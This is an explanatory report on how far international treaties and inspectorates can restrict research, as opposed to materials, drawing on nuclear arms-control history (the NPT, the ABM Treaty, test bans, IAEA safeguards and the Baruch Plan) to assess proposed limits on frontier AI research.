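# Governing Dangerous Research: Can International Bodies Restrict Development, or Only Materials?

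## What it would mean to restrict research

International control of dangerous research is a joint attempt by states to limit scientific and technical work that could lead to mass harm. Most of the experience comes from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. States have treaties on all three, and permanent inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons. In the last few years, researchers have proposed similar treaties for artificial intelligence, some of which would restrict more than hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also restrict research that contributes to more capable general-purpose AI.

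Many people think that international bodies can control physical materials and facilities but not research itself, a view this report calls the materials thesis. They argue that inspectors can weigh uranium and walk through a factory but cannot stop anyone from calculating, experimenting or writing up the results.

People who think international bodies can restrict only materials tend to conflate a legal claim with a practical one. The legal claim is that states cannot lawfully ban research by international agreement, and the practical claim is that nobody could verify or enforce such a ban even if states signed it. A single treaty clause banning a kind of research would refute the legal claim, but it would not show that the ban could be verified or enforced.

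Research here means work that produces knowledge, from theory to laboratory experiment, before anyone designs a usable product. Development means turning that knowledge into a usable weapon, device or system, including prototypes and testing. Restricting research does not always mean banning it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) explains that the draft AI treaty has one category of research that authorities would only monitor and another that would be prohibited.

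### The case for controlling materials

A good argument for the materials thesis is that a restriction must apply to something observable, because a rule that nobody can check mostly restrains people who would have behaved anyway. Knowledge is very hard to observe. A weapons calculation looks much like any other calculation, a file sent abroad leaves the original where it was, and nobody can take back a result once it is out. Plutonium is easier to observe because making it takes a reactor and a chemical plant, inspectors can weigh it, and a given kilogram can be in only one place at a time.

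Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, even with all the necessary knowledge. The rest of the world can therefore monitor the material without restricting physicists' research.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material. Its nuclei split when neutrons strike them, even slow neutrons, and release more neutrons as they split, so enough of it in one place sustains a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235. Weapons designers want about 90 percent, and enriching uranium to that level usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and someone then has to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

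The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare measured stocks with recorded ones, a method called material accountancy. The amounts that concern them, called "significant quantities", are 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233 or 25 kg of uranium-235 (Peace Research Center Prague [PRCP], 2024).

Much writing on AI governance has adopted the same logic. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many focus on hardware because software is hard to check. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, imagines a body with access to AI chip supply chains that would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium.

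Rafael Grossi, who has run the IAEA, said at a July 2026 debate between candidates for UN Secretary-General that the "diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. He had opposed global control of AI in an interview earlier that month, as РИА Новости reported in *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Grossi and Brundage may disagree less than it appears, since Grossi was talking about how companies make models and Brundage about the machines they use. Both seem to assume that inspectors need something concrete to examine.

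### From research to use

Whether that assumption is right depends a lot on what stage a weapon has reached when the inspectors arrive. The usual stages are research, development, testing, production, possession and use. The first plutonium bomb went through all of them in under seven years.

| Stage | What happened | Plutonium involved |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in 1938. In 1941 physicists at Berkeley showed that plutonium-239 is fissile. | Less than a millionth of a gram |
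| Development | From 1943, scientists at Los Alamos worked out how to squeeze a ball of plutonium with explosives until it was dense enough to explode. | None in many experiments, which used stand-in metals |
| Testing | They set off the first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. | Several kilograms |
| Production | Reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington State, turned out plutonium, and workers at Los Alamos shaped it into bomb cores. | Kilograms, in a growing flow |
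| Possession | The United States kept a stockpile after the war. | Every core in the stockpile |
| Use | An American aircraft dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. | Several kilograms |

The order is simplified. Hanford's first reactor started up in 1944, well before the test, because the test needed its plutonium. But the materials thesis depends on the right-hand column. An inspector who could measure nuclear material perfectly would have found too little to matter in 1941, and could also have missed much of the work on the bomb's design and components, which specialists call weaponization research. Once the project needed kilograms of material, an inspector with access to the plants could hardly have missed it.

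Choosing where to intervene involves a trade-off. The later stages of development are easier to detect but leave little time before someone has a weapon. The early stages leave plenty of time but are hard to detect, and they are also the most heavily dual use, meaning the same work has both peaceful and harmful uses. Fission research led to power stations as well as to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. A ban on it in 1939 would have blocked both, and every physics department in the world would have had to be persuaded to comply.

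The physicist Leó Szilárd tried something milder when he urged his colleagues to keep their fission results secret. Hatz, citing earlier historical work, describes the effort's success as limited or ambiguous at best.

### What research consumes

The weak point in the materials thesis is the picture of research as pure thought. Some research is close to that. Most of it uses up five things, and knowledge is only the first; the others are people, money, equipment and materials. Each gives an outside authority a different grip:

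- A government can classify knowledge or review papers before publication. This works poorly once several independent groups are close to the same result.
- People are countable, at least when the skill is rare. Scher takes tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for the researchers who matter to frontier AI. The estimates behind it run from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer.
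- Whoever pays for research can stop paying. That grip is strong on a university laboratory that lives on public grants and weak on a company with its own revenue.
- Equipment such as centrifuges or chip-making machines passes through factories and customs posts, where officials can ask who wants it and why.
- Materials range from the very scarce to the practically unlimited.

Pathogens, the organisms and viruses that cause disease, are hard to limit because, unlike plutonium, they reproduce. A vial of culture can be grown into a large quantity with ordinary laboratory equipment. Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, and hospitals and vaccine makers hold them for legitimate reasons. Counting vials would reveal very little about what a state intends, so the states that drafted the Biological Weapons Convention had to define their ban by purpose.

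This suggests that the materials thesis is too simple. It fits nuclear weapons because their key material is indispensable, scarce and hard to make. Where a material lacks those properties, the thesis implies that international bodies can control hardly anything.

### The parts of AI development

AI falls somewhere between plutonium and pathogens. A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers typically start with random weights and run a program that repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting its data or completing set tasks. That process is a training run. People measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, and call the computing power behind it compute. The largest runs need data centres full of specialised chips. The Nvidia H100 is a common unit for comparing them, so a cluster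 of eight H100-equivalents can do the work of eight H100s.

Algorithms are the methods for laying out the network, adjusting its weights during training, and using the data. Research produces better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. This improvement is called algorithmic progress.

The comparison with nuclear weapons, in which chips correspond to fissile material and algorithms to bomb physics, is decent but limited. According to Scher, data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to find. Model weights have no nuclear counterpart, because they are the finished product of an enormous industrial effort and yet, unlike with a bomb, anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it.

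A materials-only approach faces a worse problem with AI. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, which no research can reduce to zero, so controlling the material makes it less urgent to control the research. If AI has a comparable minimum, nobody knows what it is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that caps training compute and notes that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. PRCP makes the same point from the inspector's side, noting that the amount of compute that counts as a significant quantity would always be changing. Uncontrolled AI research would therefore gradually weaken the control on compute.

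Inspectors could detect only some of the research by monitoring chips. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP of total computation. An H100 can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so eight of them at full speed would finish in about a day and a half (in practice several days, since chips rarely run at full speed). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The other half took more, and ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a group trying to develop more advanced models would probably have to use more chips at some point, which would make it easier to detect.

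### Forbid, detect, respond

Any restriction, on research or on anything else, involves three tasks: forbidding the activity in words clear enough that people can tell what is covered, detecting breaches, and responding to them. Diplomats use "verification" mostly to mean the second task, gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Scher uses the word more broadly, for anything that makes one party justifiably more confident in another, including steps that simply make cheating less likely.

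A ban on research could have an effect even if inspectors missed much of what it prohibited. Defenders of the materials thesis, which is largely a claim about detection, sometimes overlook this and conclude that a ban would achieve nothing. Most companies and scientists obey the law for reasons other than the odds of getting caught, and Scher expects that criminalising a line of AI research would by itself drive away a lot of the people and money. It is less clear how far this applies to a government that has decided to cheat in secret, since it would not prosecute the staff of its own programme.

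The three tasks also fall to different actors, and much confusion about what "the UN" or "an IAEA for AI" could do comes from mixing these up.

Treaties bind states, and generally only those that choose to join, which can also leave on the terms the treaty sets. A party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most of the world has renounced nuclear weapons, may withdraw if it declares that extraordinary events require it. Finke expects states to insist on a similar exit from any AI agreement, since their view of the risks and benefits could change quickly. They may also decline to sign one. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between China and the United States on the pace of AI development.

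International bodies have only the powers that states give them, so the head of the UN cannot make rules for AI. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His specific request, made at the close of a summit in Barbados, was for member states to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

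The inspectorates have stronger powers, but only to detect violations. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, reviews the records of the IAEA and its chemical counterpart, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both can inspect, weigh the evidence and report. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, and the OPCW can do little beyond suspending a member's privileges, as it did with Syria in 2021. For anything harsher, they depend on governments or the UN Security Council. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Wasil recounts that stricter measures against Syria stalled there because Russia backed the Syrian government.

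States can revoke a laboratory's licence or arrest a researcher under their own law, but international inspectorates cannot. A treaty therefore restricts laboratories, companies and scientists mainly through the laws that governments pass to carry it out. According to Scher, the draft AI treaty requires each party to ensure that it "prohibits and prevents" the restricted research but includes little about how to do so. He thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. Each government would have to turn the treaty's definition of forbidden research into a criminal offence, and a vague definition would let countries draw the line in different places.

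## How treaties word the ban: research, development and testing

No general rule of international law stops states from agreeing to ban a kind of research. States can agree to almost anything by treaty, except to permit a few acts, such as slavery or wars of aggression. So the legal claim that states cannot ban research by agreement depends mostly on whether they have ever done so, which in turn depends on how one reads a few verbs in the treaties.

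The nuclear treaties are a good place to start, because their drafters chose different verbs for closely related weapons.

| Treaty | Operative words | Earliest stage it clearly bans |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the air, in space or under water | Testing, except underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | "manufacture or otherwise acquire" | Production, and probably building a prototype |
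| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | "develop, test, or deploy", for mobile and space-based systems | Field testing of a prototype |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" | Testing by nuclear explosion |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | "develop, test, produce, manufacture" | Development |

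None of the five lists research among the things it bans. The NPT explicitly protects some research. Article IV, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, preserves every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The right holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it does not protect research that Article II forbids. Whether Article II forbids any research is disputed.

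### Is designing a bomb "manufacture"?

Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Suppose one of these states has no plutonium, but it hires physicists to calculate how to compress a plutonium core and tests the explosives on a stand-in metal. Has it started manufacturing a weapon?

On a narrow reading, a ban on manufacture does not cover the work that comes before it. To manufacture something ordinarily means to make a physical object, and the drafters could have written "develop" if they had wanted to cover earlier work. They knew about the gap, because in 1966 Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's disarmament delegation, pointed out that a country takes a long series of decisions before it manufactures anything. She asked whether the ban could apply to an earlier decision, but the final text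 kept "manufacture".

Under the broad reading, whether an activity counts as "manufacture" depends on its purpose. William Foster, then head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that evidence of an intent to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. He said "manufacture" would cover building a prototype or making components useful only in a nuclear explosive. His test could cover calculations, but both of his examples are physical objects, and he did not say whether a design on paper would be a breach.

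The treaty neither defines a nuclear weapon nor identifies the evidence that would show a state is trying to make one, as the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, notes. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that a state can stay within its obligations while "a screw's turn" from a bomb. This is plausible for enriching uranium, which the treaty allows for peaceful purposes, but it overstates what the treaty permits for the rest of the bomb, since under Foster's test a set of finished components would be a breach even before final assembly. For pure calculation, the narrow reading fits the treaty's wording better and the broad reading fits its purpose better, and no court has chosen between them.

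Article II does not bind the five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, so they may design as many new warheads as they like. But Article I forbids them "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*. That plainly covers handing over a weapon design, so the NPT restricts the transfer of some knowledge even if it does not restrict producing it.

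### A ban that names development

The 2017 treaty closes much of the gap in Article II. It applies the same rules to every party, and its Article 1 lists "develop" first among the banned activities.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* interprets "develop" as covering anything intended to prepare for production, including relevant research, computer modelling of weapons and tests of key components. Dual-use items again depend on intent, so developing a guidance system counts only if it is meant for a nuclear weapon. The Monitor campaigns for the treaty and its interpretation is not binding, but it is a natural reading of the word, and under it the physicists with the stand-in metal would be breaking the law.

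The Monitor judged that all nine nuclear-armed states did things in 2020 that the article forbids, but none was in breach because none had joined the treaty. The treaty, which came into force in January 2021, also does little to detect hidden research. Parties without nuclear weapons must keep their existing IAEA safeguards, but these mainly cover nuclear material, and no one is responsible for checking government computers for weapons models.

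### The laboratory door

The ABM Treaty is the best documented attempt to decide where research ends. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 to limit defences against each other's long-range missiles, because each feared that defences on one side would drive the other to build more missiles to overcome them. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site.

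Those numbers would have meant little if either side could have perfected a system and then deployed it across the country in a few months. Article V therefore restricts development and testing as well. Each party undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The parties could still develop and test fixed land-based systems, but only at agreed ranges. The State Department (1972), explaining the treaty for the Senate, listed the American ranges as White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one as Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Neither country could have more than 15 test launchers.

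The treaty does not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators in July 1972 that the ban began where "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a working assembly of the parts that does not yet have its final form. Under this definition, a country could legally design a space weapon, build it and test it indoors, but could not test it in the field.

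Smith gave verification as an important reason for putting the line there. The treaty had no inspectors. Each country relied on its own satellites and other intelligence systems ("national technical means"), and each promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites can photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* gives the same explanation, that neither country could verify activities behind closed doors.

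This definition sorts work by where it happens rather than by its content or purpose, so two identical lasers could be classified differently because one was outdoors. Smith told the Senate that both sides understood "development" in this way, but the Soviet negotiators seem to have accepted it tacitly, and the two governments never signed an agreed definition. Hansard (1986) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked the British government what "research", "development" and "testing" meant under the treaty, a minister replied that the government had no definitions beyond the treaty and the parties' own statements.

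### The argument over space lasers

The definition came under pressure after March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included work on space-based weapons such as lasers. On the ordinary reading of Article V, the United States could study these weapons in laboratories but not test them in orbit.

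In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts. The legal argument, which the State Department's lawyer Abraham Sofaer worked out in detail, went through three provisions:

1. Article II describes an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated the list as part of the definition, so a laser was not an ABM system.
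2. Article V bans the development and testing of mobile "ABM systems", so it did not apply to lasers.
3. The only rule left for lasers was Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty, under which the parties would discuss limits on systems "based on other physical principles". Sofaer accepted that this ruled out deploying them without a further agreement, but it did not mention tests.

Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, examined the text, the later conduct of both countries and the declassified negotiating record, and found the first step wrong. The word "currently" would be pointless if the list were meant to be complete. Agreed Statement D calls the future devices "ABM systems", which Sofaer's definition rules out. When the Americans asked in September 1971 whether the Soviet draft of Article V covered "any type of present or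 future components", the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov said it did.

Supporters of the programme had some evidence on their side. Harbour accepts that Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on undefined future systems that autumn, after the two sides had provisionally settled Article V, though she thinks they were worried about fixed lasers and their own air defences. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued that a statement about systems "created in the future" only makes sense if someone is allowed to develop them. But Harbour's argument is stronger. The treaty openly allowed the development of fixed land-based systems, so the statement makes sense even if developing space-based ones was not allowed.

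Both camps agreed that research was legal but differed over what counted as research. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* included prototypes, which matches Smith's definition only as long as a prototype space weapon stays indoors. The government's lawyers also read the limits on the visible stages narrowly. In 1988 the Defense Department argued that Zenith Star, a planned laser experiment in orbit, could shoot at accelerating rockets without counting as a missile defence test, partly because the rockets would be accelerating downwards.

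The narrow reading prevailed. Within days of McFarlane's broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. Congress then refused to pay for any test beyond the narrow reading in fiscal years 1987 and 1988, and according to Harbour the administration never exceeded that reading as it understood it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

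Moscow, by contrast, sought a broader ban. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* describes a Soviet proposal in the 1985 arms talks to ban "development (including scientific research)" of space weapons. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had already admitted that such a ban would be hard to verify, particularly when the research consisted of writing papers inside a laboratory. He suggested starting with outdoor testing areas, which are usually next to laboratories and open to view. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the Americans would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

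### Explosions and what comes before them

A test ban applies later, when a weapon's designers find out whether it works. It can slow research indirectly, since a government may hesitate to rely on a new design that has never been detonated.

The 1963 treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated, bans nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. Verification was the official obstacle to a complete ban, because seismologists could not yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake at a distance. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, but the Soviet government, which regarded inspectors as spies, would accept no more than three. The three governments banned explosions in the air, in space and under water because these were easier to detect from outside the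 country.

Small underground tests were left out of the 1963 treaty because they were hard to detect, but seismometers could pick up large ones. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed in 1960 to ban underground tests above a set seismic magnitude, but the treaty contains no such limit. The weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and President John F. Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme to win over his military chiefs and the Senate. The two superpowers ultimately conducted most of their nuclear tests underground.

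The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions in every environment. It does not ban designing weapons, simulating them on computers, or running subcritical experiments, in which scientists use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Ban Monitor, however, counts these experiments as forbidden development under the 2017 treaty.

India objected during the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that the text would leave the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons in the laboratory, and it blocked consensus on the treaty in Geneva. India had a point, since the Clinton administration supported a complete ban on explosions while funding a large programme of simulation and experiments to keep the American arsenal reliable without them. But probably none of the nuclear powers would have signed a treaty that also banned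 simulation.

The 1996 treaty bans some nuclear explosions that outsiders cannot detect, so detectability does not explain where it draws its line. The nuclear powers understand it as a "zero yield" ban, which rules out even a nuclear explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton and would almost certainly miss one that small. The drafters put the boundary at the chain reaction, which is at least a clear distinction in physics and still allowed laboratories to do plenty of work.

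The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors or nuclear research programmes when governments negotiated it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the planned tests would be "noncritical" explosions, which the treaty would permit.

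### Technology without basic science

Export controls deal with knowledge more directly. Groups of supplier countries agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each member requires its own companies to get a licence before exporting them. Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods. Neither is a treaty, so the controls get their legal force from national law.

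The lists cover "technology" as well as equipment. In these regimes, the word means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item, whether it is shared as a drawing, a file or a training course. "Development" covers every stage before production and explicitly includes "design research". It therefore begins much earlier than in the ABM Treaty, where it began when work left the laboratory, and includes work that nobody outside the building could observe.

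Two exemptions remove much of science from the controls on technology. They cover information in the public domain, which anyone may pass on freely, and "basic scientific research". Wassenaar defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A physicist can therefore send a foreign colleague a paper on how gases behave at high speed, but an engineer needs a licence to email drawings for a centrifuge rotor abroad.

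The exemptions depend on the purpose of the work and whether it is already public, not on how dangerous it is. A result with alarming uses can qualify as basic research if its author had no practical aim, and once it is published, sharing it no longer requires a license. One reason is that no customs service could read every email between universities. Another is that the member states have large scientific establishments that gain from open exchange.

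Export controls also restrict only who receives the information. A company can usually do the same design research in its own country without permission, so these regimes are a weak precedent for banning research, though a better one for slowing its spread.

### Visibility and self-interest

Defenders of the materials thesis can cite Smith's testimony as strong support. Smith, a negotiator, explained that a ban on development applied only to work outside the laboratory, largely because nobody could check what happened inside. Together with the gap in the 1963 treaty, his explanation might suggest that states ban only what they can observe.

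Other cases contradict this inference. Article IX of the ABM Treaty itself bans the transfer of ABM systems to other states, and the State Department's explanation adds that the parties understood this to cover blueprints and technical descriptions "specially worked out" for building them. Satellites could not have detected the transfer of such documents. Assistance to other countries under the NPT, the smallest explosions under the 1996 treaty, and computer modelling under the 2017 treaty pose the same problem of detection. Outside the nuclear field, the Biological Weapons Convention bans development although it has no inspectorate, and the UN Security Council explicitly included research in its demands on Iraq.

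States have also left some easily detected activities unrestricted, such as large underground explosions after 1963. The American position on lasers in 1971 is perhaps the clearest example. Harbour describes secret instructions to the American negotiators to seek a ban on developing futuristic mobile systems but still allow the development and testing of fixed land-based lasers, which then looked promising. The negotiators were also told to avoid drawing attention to the loophole. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* confirms that the treaty made this exception. An anti-missile laser of that period would have needed an enormous installation, so the exception cannot have been made because such lasers were hard to detect. The Americans were protecting a programme they wanted, and giving up space lasers was a small sacrifice because hardly anyone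 expected to have one soon.

Self-interest also explains the Soviet proposal of 1985 better than visibility does. Moscow was ready to ban research that it admitted it could not check, because the research it most wanted to stop was American. The proposal may have been partly for show, since making one commits a state to little. Gromyko's fallback of starting with outdoor tests suggests that verification still limited what he thought he could get.

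Neither motive explains every case. The United States gave up very small nuclear tests in 1996 although some of its weapons scientists wanted to keep them. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a government that wants to protect its laboratories has good reason to say that nobody could inspect them. But across these treaties, states generally accept broad bans on research they do not do or do not much want, and argue for narrow bans where they are ahead. The parties to the 2017 treaty had no nuclear weapons programmes to lose. A treaty on AI research would need the signatures of the United States and China, which have the most to lose, so its drafters should expect negotiations more like those over the ABM Treaty.

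## Counting nuclear material: how IAEA safeguards work

Governments settled for counting nuclear material after they failed to agree on a much more ambitious American plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that no country be allowed to own a uranium mine or do its own research on atomic explosives. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired the committee that asked for the report. Five consultants wrote it, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was the only physicist among them.

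### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They unanimously decided it would not work on its own. A reactor that supplies heat to a power station also makes plutonium, and much of the work towards peaceful atomic energy is identical to the work towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a plant's output.

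They also thought the job was unmanageable. They cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant of a type then in use would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Someone would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers auditing accounts and looking for bad faith. Without them, the inspectorate would fall behind the field and fail to recognise new kinds of plant. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

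Their alternative was an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, enrichment plants and large reactors itself. Countries could still operate small research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually run some power stations under licence.

Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is far easier to discover a prohibited operation than to tell whether somebody is misusing a lawful one. This is probably the report's most useful idea, and it applies to much more than uranium.

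The consultants listed research and development in atomic explosives among the dangerous activities, alongside mining and enrichment, and left nearly all other research to countries and universities. They wanted the Authority's own scientists to do the explosives research. Nobody knew yet what other bombs were possible, and the consultants thought a ban on finding out would be hard to enforce, and dangerous because ignorance of such weapons was also a threat. So in 1946 serious planners thought an international body could take over a whole field of research, an option people tend to overlook when they debate whether to ban research or leave it alone.

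Even this plan to control research depended on controlling a material. It was much weaker at detecting secret research than secret mines, but it could tolerate missing some bomb designers because the Authority would hold the uranium. The consultants were rightly confident that no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction, and they admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron could.

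The consultants were too optimistic about some technical matters. They hoped to "denature" plutonium and uranium-235 by mixing in other isotopes (variants of the same element), so that countries could burn the mixture in power reactors but could not readily make bombs from it. This works for uranium but works badly for plutonium, because designers can make a bomb from almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes that a reactor produces. But the consultants did warn that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as the science changed, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

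### Baruch's version and Moscow's answer

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and its "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. It mainly added penalties that the treaty would fix in advance and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. These would apply to offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or running a dangerous project without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the consultants had.

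Baruch's reason was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might, by his estimate, have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different sequence. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, summarised the proposal as a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The American sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to the Authority while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet one would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

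The Soviet position on inspection softened. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. The Americans gave less ground. According to Time's *Atomic Age*, Baruch demanded that Gromyko agree within three days, and even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked the inflexibility.

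The UN commission backed Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

A softer plan would probably have failed too. The attack on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but Stalin had already started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the programme and had not expected Truman to give up American bombs either. This is one man's recollection, although the crash programme supports it. The plan's failure in 1946 is evidence about what rival governments will accept, but it provides very little evidence about whether the Authority could have done its job, because nobody ever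 tried international ownership.

### An agency that needs permission

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA's Statute came into force in 1957. The Agency does not run the world's mines or enrichment plants, and a country's membership alone does not allow the Agency to inspect it. As Rockwood explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013), a state has to consent, usually by signing a safeguards agreement.

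Early agreements covered only particular reactors or supplies of material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the rules for these agreements, which give the Agency far less power than Lilienthal wanted. Inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, and they must keep their visits to the minimum that effective safeguards require. The Agency may not ask a country to stop building a plant unless its governing Board explicitly decides to. A country can also ask the Agency to suspend safeguards on material while its scientists use it for research. The limit is about a kilogram of plutonium, which is too little for most bombs but a very large amount for a laboratory, or a comparable amount of enriched uranium.

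The NPT widened the coverage of safeguards by requiring each party without nuclear weapons to accept them on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind, according to the IAEA (2025).

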